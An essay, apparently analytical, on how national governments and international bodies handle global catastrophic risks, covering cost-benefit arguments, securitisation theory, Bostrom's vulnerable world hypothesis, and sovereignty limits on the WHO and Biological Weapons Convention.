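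In a US population of 330 million, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 181,500 lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that all the costs come at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end, and discount the benefits at 7% a year. The benefits are then worth $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of that value goes to Americans already alive, so the result doesn't depend on special concern for future generations.

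They regard these inputs as cautious and also give a more favourable version. Their formula makes it easy to work out how large a country would have to be for the programme to pay for itself, if its government valued lives as the American government does:

| | Cautious version | More favourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk over the decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
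| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to the United States | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | 20 |
| Population needed for the benefit to cover $400 billion | 204 million | 16 million |

The weakest input is the estimate of how much the programme would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them, which can only be a judgement. In the cautious version, the programme breaks even if it cuts risk by about 0.06 percentage points, so there isn't much room for error. The more favourable version leaves a great deal of room, but mainly because it assumes a cut five times as large.

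Their case is firmer for the programme's pandemic measures, which make up over 90% of the costs they itemise. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. Pandemics of that size happen about once a century, so this reduction would mean preventing one in five of them. That would be worthwhile without any estimate of the chance of human extinction. In 2019 the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity.

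The argument therefore justifies a big increase in spending by a large, rich state, but it is much weaker for a small one. New Zealand, with just over five million people, would gain about $10 billion on the cautious figures and $130 billion on the favourable ones, both far below the programme's $400 billion cost. The favourable figures would just about justify the programme for the Netherlands, but the cost is around a third of a year's Dutch output, and spending the money wouldn't give the Dutch government authority over American missiles or foreign laboratories. China and India have enough people to justify the programme even on the cautious figures if they value a statistical life at about $1 million, but a poorer country's figure may well be lower.

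How much national interest can achieve also depends on the type of good. It works best for single best efforts, such as research on vaccines or AI safety, because the United States can pay for the work alone and other countries can use the results. A small state can still gain from a modest contribution, such as a cheap study that nobody else has done. For goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, Shulman and Thornley accept that some measures need a coalition. Their example is replacing fossil fuels, which they consider too expensive for any one nation but worthwhile for a group that shares the cost. They also describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. America alone would lose by it on the cautious figures, but America, Japan and Germany together would just about break even if all three valued lives at the American rate.

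With weakest-link goods, a small state may matter as much as a large one, since an outbreak can begin in either. Each has some national interest in improving its own surveillance, but a large state also has to worry about countries that can't afford to. The waste-water network in the American programme covers only the United States. Shulman and Thornley mention a worldwide version, which might require America to pay other governments large fees, but they place it among the measures that would impose extreme costs on people alive today. Cheaper help for a few poorly equipped countries might pass the cost-benefit test.

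Money is hardly the obstacle to mutual restraint, since the nuclear measures in the programme would probably cost less than $10 billion over the decade. The United States could take its land-based missiles off high alert on its own, but it needs Russia's agreement to revive the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A government may even believe that the national interest requires it to take a risk. If it expects a rival to build a dangerous AI system anyway, a cost-benefit analysis that counts only its own citizens could favour building one first. A small state without nuclear weapons or dangerous AI systems can contribute little through its own restraint.

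### Why governments neglect rare disasters

Free-riding between countries can't fully explain why America doesn't spend more on reducing global risks, because the benefits to Americans alone would cover the cost. Shulman and Thornley point to a similar problem inside each country. Almost everyone would benefit from a safer world, but it is in hardly anyone's interest to campaign for one, because the campaigner bears much of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians also gain few votes by preventing a disaster.

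The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener adds an explanation that applies even if no government is trying to shift the cost. In the "tragedy of the commons", each user of a shared resource, such as a fishery, has a reason to take too much. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of his lecture from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, explains that societies can overcome that tragedy if they learn from experience to act together, as when fishermen see the catch shrink and agree on limits. Governments can't learn this way from a catastrophe that comes once in many centuries, so they may neglect it even if all of them would gain from preventing it.

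Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, observes that the public is often more worried than experts after a plane crash or a chemical spill, but experts are more worried about rare catastrophes. A politician who follows public opinion will therefore do too little about them. Wiener argues that the inability to learn from experience with such catastrophes is a better reason for acting early than scientific uncertainty is. But he warns that precautions need careful analysis, because a measure against one catastrophe can make another more likely. For example, a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses to prepare vaccines could let one escape.

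Some officials describe their own work in similar terms. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Many were sceptical about existing arrangements, and several said that improvements usually came only after a disaster. In early 2020 a UN policy lead on health security said of pandemics, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". The sample included some very senior people, but the researchers found interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, so it can't show how common these views are.

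COVID-19 suggests that even a disaster may not be enough to make a state do much more to prevent the next one. Shulman and Thornley report that by 2022, US funding to prevent another pandemic had not increased much. One major spending bill originally included $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention, about one six-thousandth of the estimated cost of COVID-19, but Congress removed the money before the bill became law.

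## Should security policy protect humanity rather than the nation?

A government that understood its national interest perfectly would spend more on preventing catastrophes, but it would still ignore most of the potential deaths, because most of the people at risk live in other countries. States keep armies, intelligence services and emergency powers to defend the nation. Some security scholars think this aim is too narrow and want states to defend humanity with similar urgency. Their critics worry about what powerful governments might do in humanity's name.

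### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, many times as many as terrorism, but governments have passed much more sweeping emergency laws against terrorists than against bad drivers. The theory of securitisation offers an explanation. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver first proposed it, and he developed it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a danger does not become a security issue simply by being serious. As Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, explains, people have to make it one, roughly as follows:

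1. Someone with a public voice, usually a political leader, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable.
2. The speaker names the thing that needs protection, which theorists call the "referent object". Usually it is the state or the nation.
3. An audience whose consent matters, such as a parliament or the electorate, accepts the claim or at least does not oppose it.
4. The speaker can then take measures that everyday politics would not allow, such as secrecy or the suspension of rights.

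After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush presented terrorism as a threat to the nation, and Congress agreed. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2024) note that the Patriot Act followed within 45 days and allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them.

The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, since a leader can securitise an imaginary danger and audiences may never accept a real one as a threat. Wæver compared securitisation to raising a bet, because a leader who declares that survival is at stake suffers politically even when the audience agrees. He generally preferred "less security, more politics", because ordinary politics leaves more room for disagreement.

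Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, extended securitisation theory to claims made on behalf of something larger than a state, such as humanity or civilisation. Their four proposed examples of this "macrosecuritisation" are the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. The steps are the same, but the audience is much harder to win over, because someone who speaks for humanity has to persuade many governments, none of which has to obey, whereas a president needs the support of one legislature.

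It is also less clear what a successful claim permits. National laws usually set out what a government may do in an emergency. Vuori points out that global emergencies tend to lack such legislation, so an international declaration of a climate emergency mostly acknowledges the danger and gives nobody new powers.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, judge that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. The Cold War and the war on terror influenced governments' actions far more. In both, a superpower declared the threat and could point to a human enemy. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping to unite the world against a danger that all the great powers help to create.

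### Sears's existential security

The political scientist Nathan Sears argues in *Existential security* (2020) that governments should treat the survival of humankind as a matter of security. He limits the idea to threats that people cause and that could end civilisation or the species, which excludes asteroids and volcanoes.

His proposal had two rivals. One was national security, which he associates in another article, *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, with military force, the balance of power and self-help. The other was human security, which the UN Development Programme popularised in 1994 as a way of putting individual people ahead of states. In ordinary use, the three differ as follows:

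| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The state, its territory and its citizens | Individual people everywhere | Humankind |
| Main threats | Hostile states and armed groups | Hunger, disease, repression and violence | Human-made threats to civilisation or survival |
| Means | Armed force, alliances and deterrence | Development, human rights and protection of civilians | Mutual restraint, resilience and broad capabilities, through states and global institutions |
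| Time frame | Current rivalries and the wars they might cause | Mostly the lives of people now living | Many generations |

Human security already covers everyone, but it concentrates on the dangers of daily life. A programme that halved malaria deaths, for example, would be a major success for human security but would not change the risk of nuclear war.

Sears's more serious complaint about national security is that applying it could make the threats to humanity worse. Under nuclear deterrence, for example, each side tries to make itself safe by threatening to destroy the other, and if deterrence fails, neither may survive. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) describes a war game about Taiwan run by an American think tank and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three of its 15 rounds ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds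 of millions of casualties. A war game can show how players with national aims might end up in such a war, but not how likely one is. Defenders of deterrence can reply that the nuclear powers have avoided an all-out war for eight decades. That record is consistent with deterrence working, but it could also be due to luck.

Lewis-Jones concedes that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national interest. If he is right, governments will restrain themselves mainly for the sake of their own citizens, and officially making humanity the object of security policy will make less difference than Sears hoped. Protecting the nation and protecting humanity still lead to different policies when a state could save itself by endangering everyone else. For example, a country might make itself safer by destroying its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack, while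 smoke from the burning cities caused famine on other continents.

### The case for putting one's own country first

A government can have good reasons to favour its own citizens even if every life is equally valuable. Its officials know which hospitals flood and which instructions people will follow. Its citizens pay taxes and obey its laws, partly in return for protection, and in a democracy they can vote it out if it fails them. A minister who spent the flood budget on reducing the risk of a distant war would have to explain that choice to citizens who never agreed to it.

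There is some evidence that this kind of accountability saves lives. Cremer and Kemp cite research indicating that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. They add that citizens are often more cautious than their governments about catastrophic risks, and argue that voters are unlikely to tolerate a danger that could kill a large share of them.

In "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?" (1988), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that a duty to everyone can justify states putting their own people first. He compared states to lifeguards. Every swimmer's life matters equally, but swimmers are safer if one person has the job of watching them than if everyone on the beach has a vague duty to help. States divide the job of protecting humanity in a similar way, with each responsible for its own people. But if a lifeguard is missing or can't cope, the duty falls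 on the other people on the beach.

In a global catastrophe, a national government is often in the position of the lifeguard who can't cope. Nigeria's government is responsible for protecting Nigerians, but it can't prevent a war between Russia and the United States that would ruin Nigerian harvests. The Russian and American governments could prevent that war, but they are responsible for other people. Goodin's argument therefore supports putting the nation first on floods and hospitals much better than on nuclear weapons.

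Giving priority to one's own people is also different from endangering others. A father may feed his own children before his neighbour's, but he may not speed past the neighbour's house to get his children to school on time. A state that runs an unsafe laboratory or keeps its missiles on high alert is like the speeding father. Even someone who thinks a state owes foreigners very little help can insist that it take into account the foreigners its own activities might kill.

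Accountability is also weakest where the weapons are most destructive. Cremer and Kemp point out that the United States gave the president alone the ability to launch a nuclear attack. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later. American voters couldn't have reviewed that decision in time, and most of the people killed would have had no vote in American elections.

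### Foreigners and future generations

Cosmopolitans believe that everyone has equal moral worth, whatever their nationality. In reply to the argument from accountability, they say that if people deserve a say over a government because it has power over their lives, foreigners whom its weapons or laboratories could kill deserve to have their interests counted too.

Giving foreign lives even a small weight can greatly increase a policy's estimated benefit. On cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley's programme would save 181,500 American lives on average, and at least five million lives worldwide (0.1% of the five billion deaths in their scenario). If the US government counted a foreign life as a tenth of an American one, the benefit would more than triple. This would justify many measures that national interest alone would not, though the government would be asking its taxpayers to pay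 for them.

The accountability argument is even weaker when applied to future people. Future Americans can't vote or complain any more than future Nigerians can, so an elected government has no more reason to answer to its voters' descendants than to anyone else's, apart from how its current voters feel about them.

But concern for future people can also lead to extreme conclusions. One estimate that Cremer and Kemp describe as low-range puts the number of people who could still live on Earth at 10^16, or ten thousand trillion. If each of them counts as much as someone alive today, reducing the chance of extinction by one in ten million is worth a billion lives (10^16 × 10^-7 = 10^9). A government could then justify the deaths of a billion living people to achieve a reduction in risk too small to measure. Cremer and Kemp doubt that any diverse group of citizens would accept such a trade.

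They object to the arithmetic, which a person can reject while still caring about future generations. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. Since the benefits to people alive today would justify the cost of a programme like Shulman and Thornley's, governments can do a great deal for future generations before they have to decide how much a possible life is worth.

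### Bostrom's argument for a global authority

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument that somebody may have to overrule a government. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. Nobody can put a ball back once it is out. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

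To show how dangerous a discovery could be, Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard might have kept the secret for a time, but other scientists would have found it too. Extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would then have destroyed cities. Bostrom considers it lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

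His hypothesis concerns what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", a world in which states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves problems of cooperation between states, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation at great cost to themselves. He counts as "devastation" anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The argument for global authority then runs like this:

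1. If technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic condition.
2. Technological development will continue.
3. A general defence against such capabilities requires much stronger preventive policing and global governance.
4. Devastation would be bad enough to outweigh the reasonable objections to those powers.
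5. Governments should therefore create those powers, in some cases before the dangerous technology exists.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says that drawing any definite policy conclusion from it would require weighing other considerations.

A rough calculation shows why Bostrom thinks ordinary policing would be inadequate. Suppose one person in ten million would use a cheap weapon that could destroy a city. In a world of eight billion people, that makes 800 potential attackers, and a police system that stopped 99% of them would still lose eight cities. Policing also does not restrain governments. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, two well-policed states could still destroy each other, so the argument also requires cooperation between states.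 According to Cremer and Kemp, Bostrom would accept a world government, a sufficiently powerful single state or a very robust system of cooperation between states, so even if every premise is true, the argument does not show that the world needs one government.

The measures needed to protect humanity would bring serious dangers of their own. Bostrom writes that a general defence against cheap weapons of mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Cremer and Kemp describe one version, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials who monitor the tags can send drones or the police. Whoever controlled that system would have more power over ordinary life than any past dictator. Greaves points out that a totalitarian regime with permanent control of the world would itself be an existential catastrophe, and its subjects would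 have no foreign country to escape to. Suppose the system cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2% but carried an 8% chance of permanent tyranny. The added risk of tyranny would then be as large as the reduction in the risk of devastation.

The critics also reject some of the premises. Cremer and Kemp doubt that technological development has to continue in every direction. They point to the 1976 convention against hostile uses of environmental modification, which seems to have curbed research on using the weather as a weapon. They find little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also argue that the organisations most likely to create a catastrophic technology, such as powerful states and enormous technology companies, are often the ones that would run the surveillance. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*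 (2018), is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

The convention on weather weapons is modest evidence that states can give up any technology they like, since few armies would have found those weapons very useful. The more practical difficulty with Bostrom's argument is that governments would have to accept a known danger, unchecked power, as protection against inventions that nobody can yet describe. Bostrom also lists narrower precautions against foreseeable dangers. Governments could check the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories, or have a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that buyers don't need their own machines. These measures would work better if many countries adopted them, but they don't require anyone to watch the whole population.

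### Who speaks for humanity?

A global authority would need somebody to decide what humanity wants. Even without such an authority, a state can claim the right to act for humanity. In *Existential security*, a response to Sears's article of the same name, Hobson and Corry (2023) fear that the result would be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They point out that earlier champions of humanity and civilisation excluded the people they called savages, and often did violence to them. They expect a similar bias from a small security elite working within today's hierarchy of states.

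A government can use a global cause for local purposes, as China did with the war on terror. According to Vuori, the Chinese government described unrest in Xinjiang as counter-revolution and separatism until September 2001, then adopted the language of the war on terror and called it terrorism. Its campaign there later escalated to internment camps. The repression had local causes and began before 2001, but the new language gave the government a justification that other countries were already using. Vuori observes that claims about global security often hide who is making them, which lends moral weight to the interests of a particular state.

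Critics from poorer countries made related complaints long before anyone wrote about existential security. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain attacked an American research institute for ranking India and China among the countries most responsible for climate change. They objected to treating methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field like carbon dioxide from a rich family's car, and argued that everyone should have an equal share of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, used the phrase "nuclear apartheid" for an order in which a few states kept such weapons while telling other states not to have them.

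These two criticisms have different targets. Singh was defending India's freedom to arm itself against an order that other states controlled. He objected to unequal authority, which is no reason to ignore the foreigners whom Indian weapons might kill. Agarwal and Narain wanted a more consistent global perspective, one that counted people equally and took account of who had caused the harm. A total of the danger to "humanity" would not satisfy them unless it also showed who creates the danger and who suffers from it.

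Cremer and Kemp also ask who decides what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress belongs in the same category as extinction. They doubt that most people would agree, and note that much of the research on existential risk takes place in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, often with money from billionaires. As they acknowledge, an unusual view isn't wrong just because few people hold it. But it is a poor basis for policies that would affect everyone, especially if readers of a risk assessment can't see that the assessment depends on it.

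They would separate the study of catastrophes from debates about which futures are worth having. That separation answers much of their own objection to the global perspective. Almost everyone can agree that the death of a tenth of humanity would be terrible, whether or not they think people ought to settle other planets. The objection is much stronger against an authority that can compel, because compulsion usually means choosing between values. For example, one person might see a ban on a line of research as a sensible precaution, while another might see it as the loss of humanity's future.

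### Emergencies with no end

Existential security borrows the language of emergency from national security, and Hobson and Corry are uneasy about that too. A threat, such as an army on the border, eventually leads to an attack or is withdrawn, whereas a risk is only the possibility of harm and may last as long as the technology that creates it. A government that took emergency powers because of the risk of an engineered pandemic could never truthfully say that the risk had gone. Hobson and Corry therefore fear that exceptional measures would spread and become a normal part of government.

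Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that emergency powers can do harm even in ordinary disasters. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the severity and size of the disaster. This doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, since governments may turn to them when a response is already going badly. But the finding is a reason to doubt that the scale of a danger is enough to justify emergency powers.

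The danger of permanent emergency comes from treating an issue as a security matter, whichever group the policy is meant to protect. The Patriot Act, for example, was a national measure. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, describes the same fears about treating climate change as a security issue, including that it would lead to stronger executive power, secrecy and the suspension of individual rights. A government can add foreign deaths to its risk register, or pay for a neighbour's disease surveillance, without declaring an emergency.

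The debate about AI contains both kinds of language. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a Colombian journal, analyses 25 statements by government agencies, technical organisations and the media. Some present AI as a contest with named adversaries, as the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* does, and this language helps to legitimise extraordinary measures. Others describe AI as a risk to manage through prevention and ordinary regulation. So talk of risk doesn't always lead to the endless emergency that Hobson and Corry fear, although 25 statements are too few to show which kind of language will prevail.

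Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to judge proposals for reducing catastrophic risk, through surveys and deliberative assemblies. This is easier to arrange within a country, where a parliament can act on the results, than worldwide. In 2021 a Global Assembly on climate change recruited about 100 people from around the world by lottery, but no government had to follow their advice.

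## How does sovereignty limit global risk governance?

The Global Assembly's members had no power over any government, but even treaty organisations with permanent staff and binding rules often have little power over governments. A rule usually binds a state only if the state has accepted it. A government can refuse to join an agreement, or join with reservations. Once it has joined, it can still block decisions that need everyone's consent, withhold data, turn inspectors away, stop paying or leave. The World Health Organization has faced all of these obstacles in its work on pandemics, even though almost every government wants early warning of a new disease.

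### Joining with conditions

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states, three more than belong to the United Nations. One reason is that, under the WHO's constitution, new health regulations bind every member that doesn't object by a deadline, whereas an ordinary treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

Governments can still object to particular parts. The United States accepted the current regulations, which took effect in 2007, with a reservation about its federal system. The federal government promised only to bring duties that fall to the states to their attention, with a favourable recommendation. This was a substantial exception because the states run much of American disease surveillance.

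After COVID-19, the WHO's members adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations in June 2024. These created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They took effect in most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them that July, as did a few others, including Italy. The American government claimed that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns, but the director-general's recommendations still aren't binding. A state that rejects the amendments but remains a party to the regulations is still bound by the older version, so countries now follow different rules.

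### Withholding data and refusing inspectors

Under the regulations, officials who learn of an outbreak have to assess whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also follow up rumours and press reports, and the government concerned then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

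The WHO learned of COVID-19 on 31 December 2019, when its office in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission, rather than through a notification from China. It asked the government for confirmation on 1 January and received details of 44 cases on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about 5 January, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission. Chinese officials publicly confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. If infections were doubling every five days, they would have multiplied sixteenfold in the 20 days between the notice and that confirmation.

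Chinese secrecy explains only part of the delay. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency, and the director-general declared one on 30 January. An independent panel that reviewed the response for the WHO concluded in 2021 that he could have done so about a week earlier. It also found that many governments then waited through most of February, until the virus was spreading among their own people. Nothing obliged them to act on the WHO's warning.

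States face no penalty for breaking the WHO's disease-reporting rules and may suffer for following them. South Africa reported the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021. Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours the next day, and dozens of other governments soon imposed bans, against the WHO's advice. Such bans give governments a reason to wait for further test results before reporting an outbreak.

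The WHO also cannot investigate an outbreak in a country without an invitation. An international team reached Wuhan in January 2021, a year after the first cases, to study the origins of the virus with Chinese scientists. Its members asked for the raw data on 174 early patients but received summaries. In July China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase, which included laboratory audits. In 2025 the WHO's advisory group on the virus's origins reported that it still lacked hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients and details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets. The missing evidence could help show whether the pandemic began with an animal or a laboratory, which matters for preventing the next one.

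### Samples in return for vaccines

Poorer countries have another reason to withhold information. Under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, states have sovereign rights over the genetic resources in their territory, and many governments take this to include viruses. Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories around the start of 2007, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The dispute led in 2011 to an agreement, limited to influenza, under which manufacturers that use the WHO's influenza network promise the WHO a share of their vaccines in a pandemic.

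The Pandemic Agreement is meant to extend this kind of exchange to other diseases. The World Health Assembly, where all WHO members meet, adopted it on 20 May 2025, and the WHO describes it as legally binding. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against it and 11 abstained. The United States, which was already leaving the WHO, took no part. The agreement needs 60 ratifications to come into force, and governments can't sign or ratify it until they have agreed on an annex on pathogens.

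Worries about sovereignty shaped the text of the WHO's pandemic agreement. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the WHO, reports in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) that Article 22 states that nothing in the agreement lets the organisation impose vaccination mandates or lockdowns. The clause took no power away from the WHO, which had never been able to impose either, and it didn't satisfy opponents who regard the agreement as a threat to national control.

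Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic emergency, Rebel News reports, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of its output of the relevant vaccines, tests and treatments. The manufacturer would donate at least half of that and offer the rest at affordable prices. Negotiators still have to define "participating manufacturer".

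Countries also disagree about who should control the information. Richer countries want researchers and companies to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries object that nobody could then trace which company had used a sequence or hold it to its obligations. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a "federated model" that the African countries have proposed. Samples and data would stay under national or regional control, and a manufacturer would need both an access agreement with the country or region and a contract with the WHO.

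Both sides have a reasonable concern. A scientist designing a test in the first days of an outbreak can't wait for a contract, but a country that hands over a sequence unconditionally loses most of its bargaining power. Pakistan, speaking for its region, told the negotiators that countries will share quickly when they "can see what comes back". In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that some delegations think the stakes justify taking time. The article was written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

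The WHO's members missed their first deadline for finishing the annex to the pandemic agreement, in May 2026, and extended the talks by a year. The ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports progress on how to share the benefits through legally binding arrangements, with three more rounds planned between January and March 2027. In principle the Assembly could adopt the annex by a two-thirds vote, but the outvoted countries could decline to ratify it, and the majority would gain very little if those were the countries with the vaccine factories.

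### Paying and leaving

The United States was the WHO's largest donor and gave it about $1.3 billion in 2022–23. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, with about $260 million of US dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations for the current year, but the WHO has no way to enforce that condition.

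The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and said its workforce would shrink by nearly a quarter by mid-2026. The remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20%. These dues had provided only a small part of the budget. Most of the rest was voluntary money that donors had reserved for particular projects, so a donor can influence the organisation's work without persuading anyone else or threatening to leave.

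The loss of data is harder to measure. In January 2025 the US government told staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which runs one of the WHO's main influenza laboratories, to stop working with the WHO immediately. The break was not complete, since American scientists still joined the meeting the following month that chose strains for the next flu vaccine. Washington has also sought samples and health data through deals with individual African governments. Kenya signed the first in December 2025, and a Kenyan court suspended the transfer of health data within days. Such deals let a country set its own terms with a much poorer partner, but it needs dozens of them to get what the WHO's network already provides.

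On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies besides the WHO, including 31 connected to the UN. Among them were the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The IPCC has no authority over anyone, so limiting an international body's power doesn't guarantee that states will stay in it.

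A state that stays in an international body can also withhold money. The United States owed the UN's regular budget about $2.2 billion in early 2026. Under the UN Charter, a member whose arrears reach two years' dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but not in the Security Council. *A system under stress* (Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, 2026) lists chronic underfunding, political gridlock and weak enforcement among the limits on international bodies. These problems overlap, since a large contributor can use its money to get its way. In 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget.

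### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no body that checks whether its members comply. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it.

From 1995 to 2001 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. By July 2001 the chairman had a compromise text. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, records that more than 50 of about 55 participating states had supported it as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept it even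 with changes.

The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gave partly technical reasons for rejecting the protocol. Factories that can make the ingredients of chemical weapons are fairly few and easy to recognise, but almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors could visit only a small and nearly random sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Mahley argued that such visits would endanger American biodefence work and trade secrets and have almost no chance of exposing an illegal programme.

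The technical argument is strong, and better drafting would not have removed it. But a list of declared sites might still have helped a little, because an undeclared site would have looked suspicious once found. The U.S. decision to reject the protocol was also partly political. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Secretary of State Colin Powell thought the previous administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. They also report that Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, said it would have "embraced" the protocol. The delegations couldn't agree on a final report because they disagreed about whether to blame the United States.

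In *The BWC Protocol*, Ward (2004) argues that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection. Russia wanted to define permitted quantities of dangerous agents, which he believes would have sheltered illegal work. Iran and others wanted to dismantle the export controls that kept sensitive equipment from them. Every decision required consensus, so each could hold out until it got its way. The broad support for the chairman's text counts against this argument, although a state that accepts a draft as a basis for decision can still refuse the final version. Because the United States rejected the protocol, the argument was never tested.

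The members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group also decides by consensus. By the end of its ninth session in August 2026, delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5% of its draft report, according to *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), a daily report by the analyst Richard Guthrie for CBW Events. But the agreed paragraphs bind nobody unless the whole report passes, and the group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December.

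The disputes resemble those of 2001. Exporting countries want to decide for themselves who may buy sensitive materials, and importing countries want protection against refusals. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, and reports that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. Russia's position is unclear. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called in September for a binding protocol with effective verification, according to Interfax's *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами*. Yet CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) explains that Russian objections about observers had kept the convention's annual meetings to little more than formalities since 2022.

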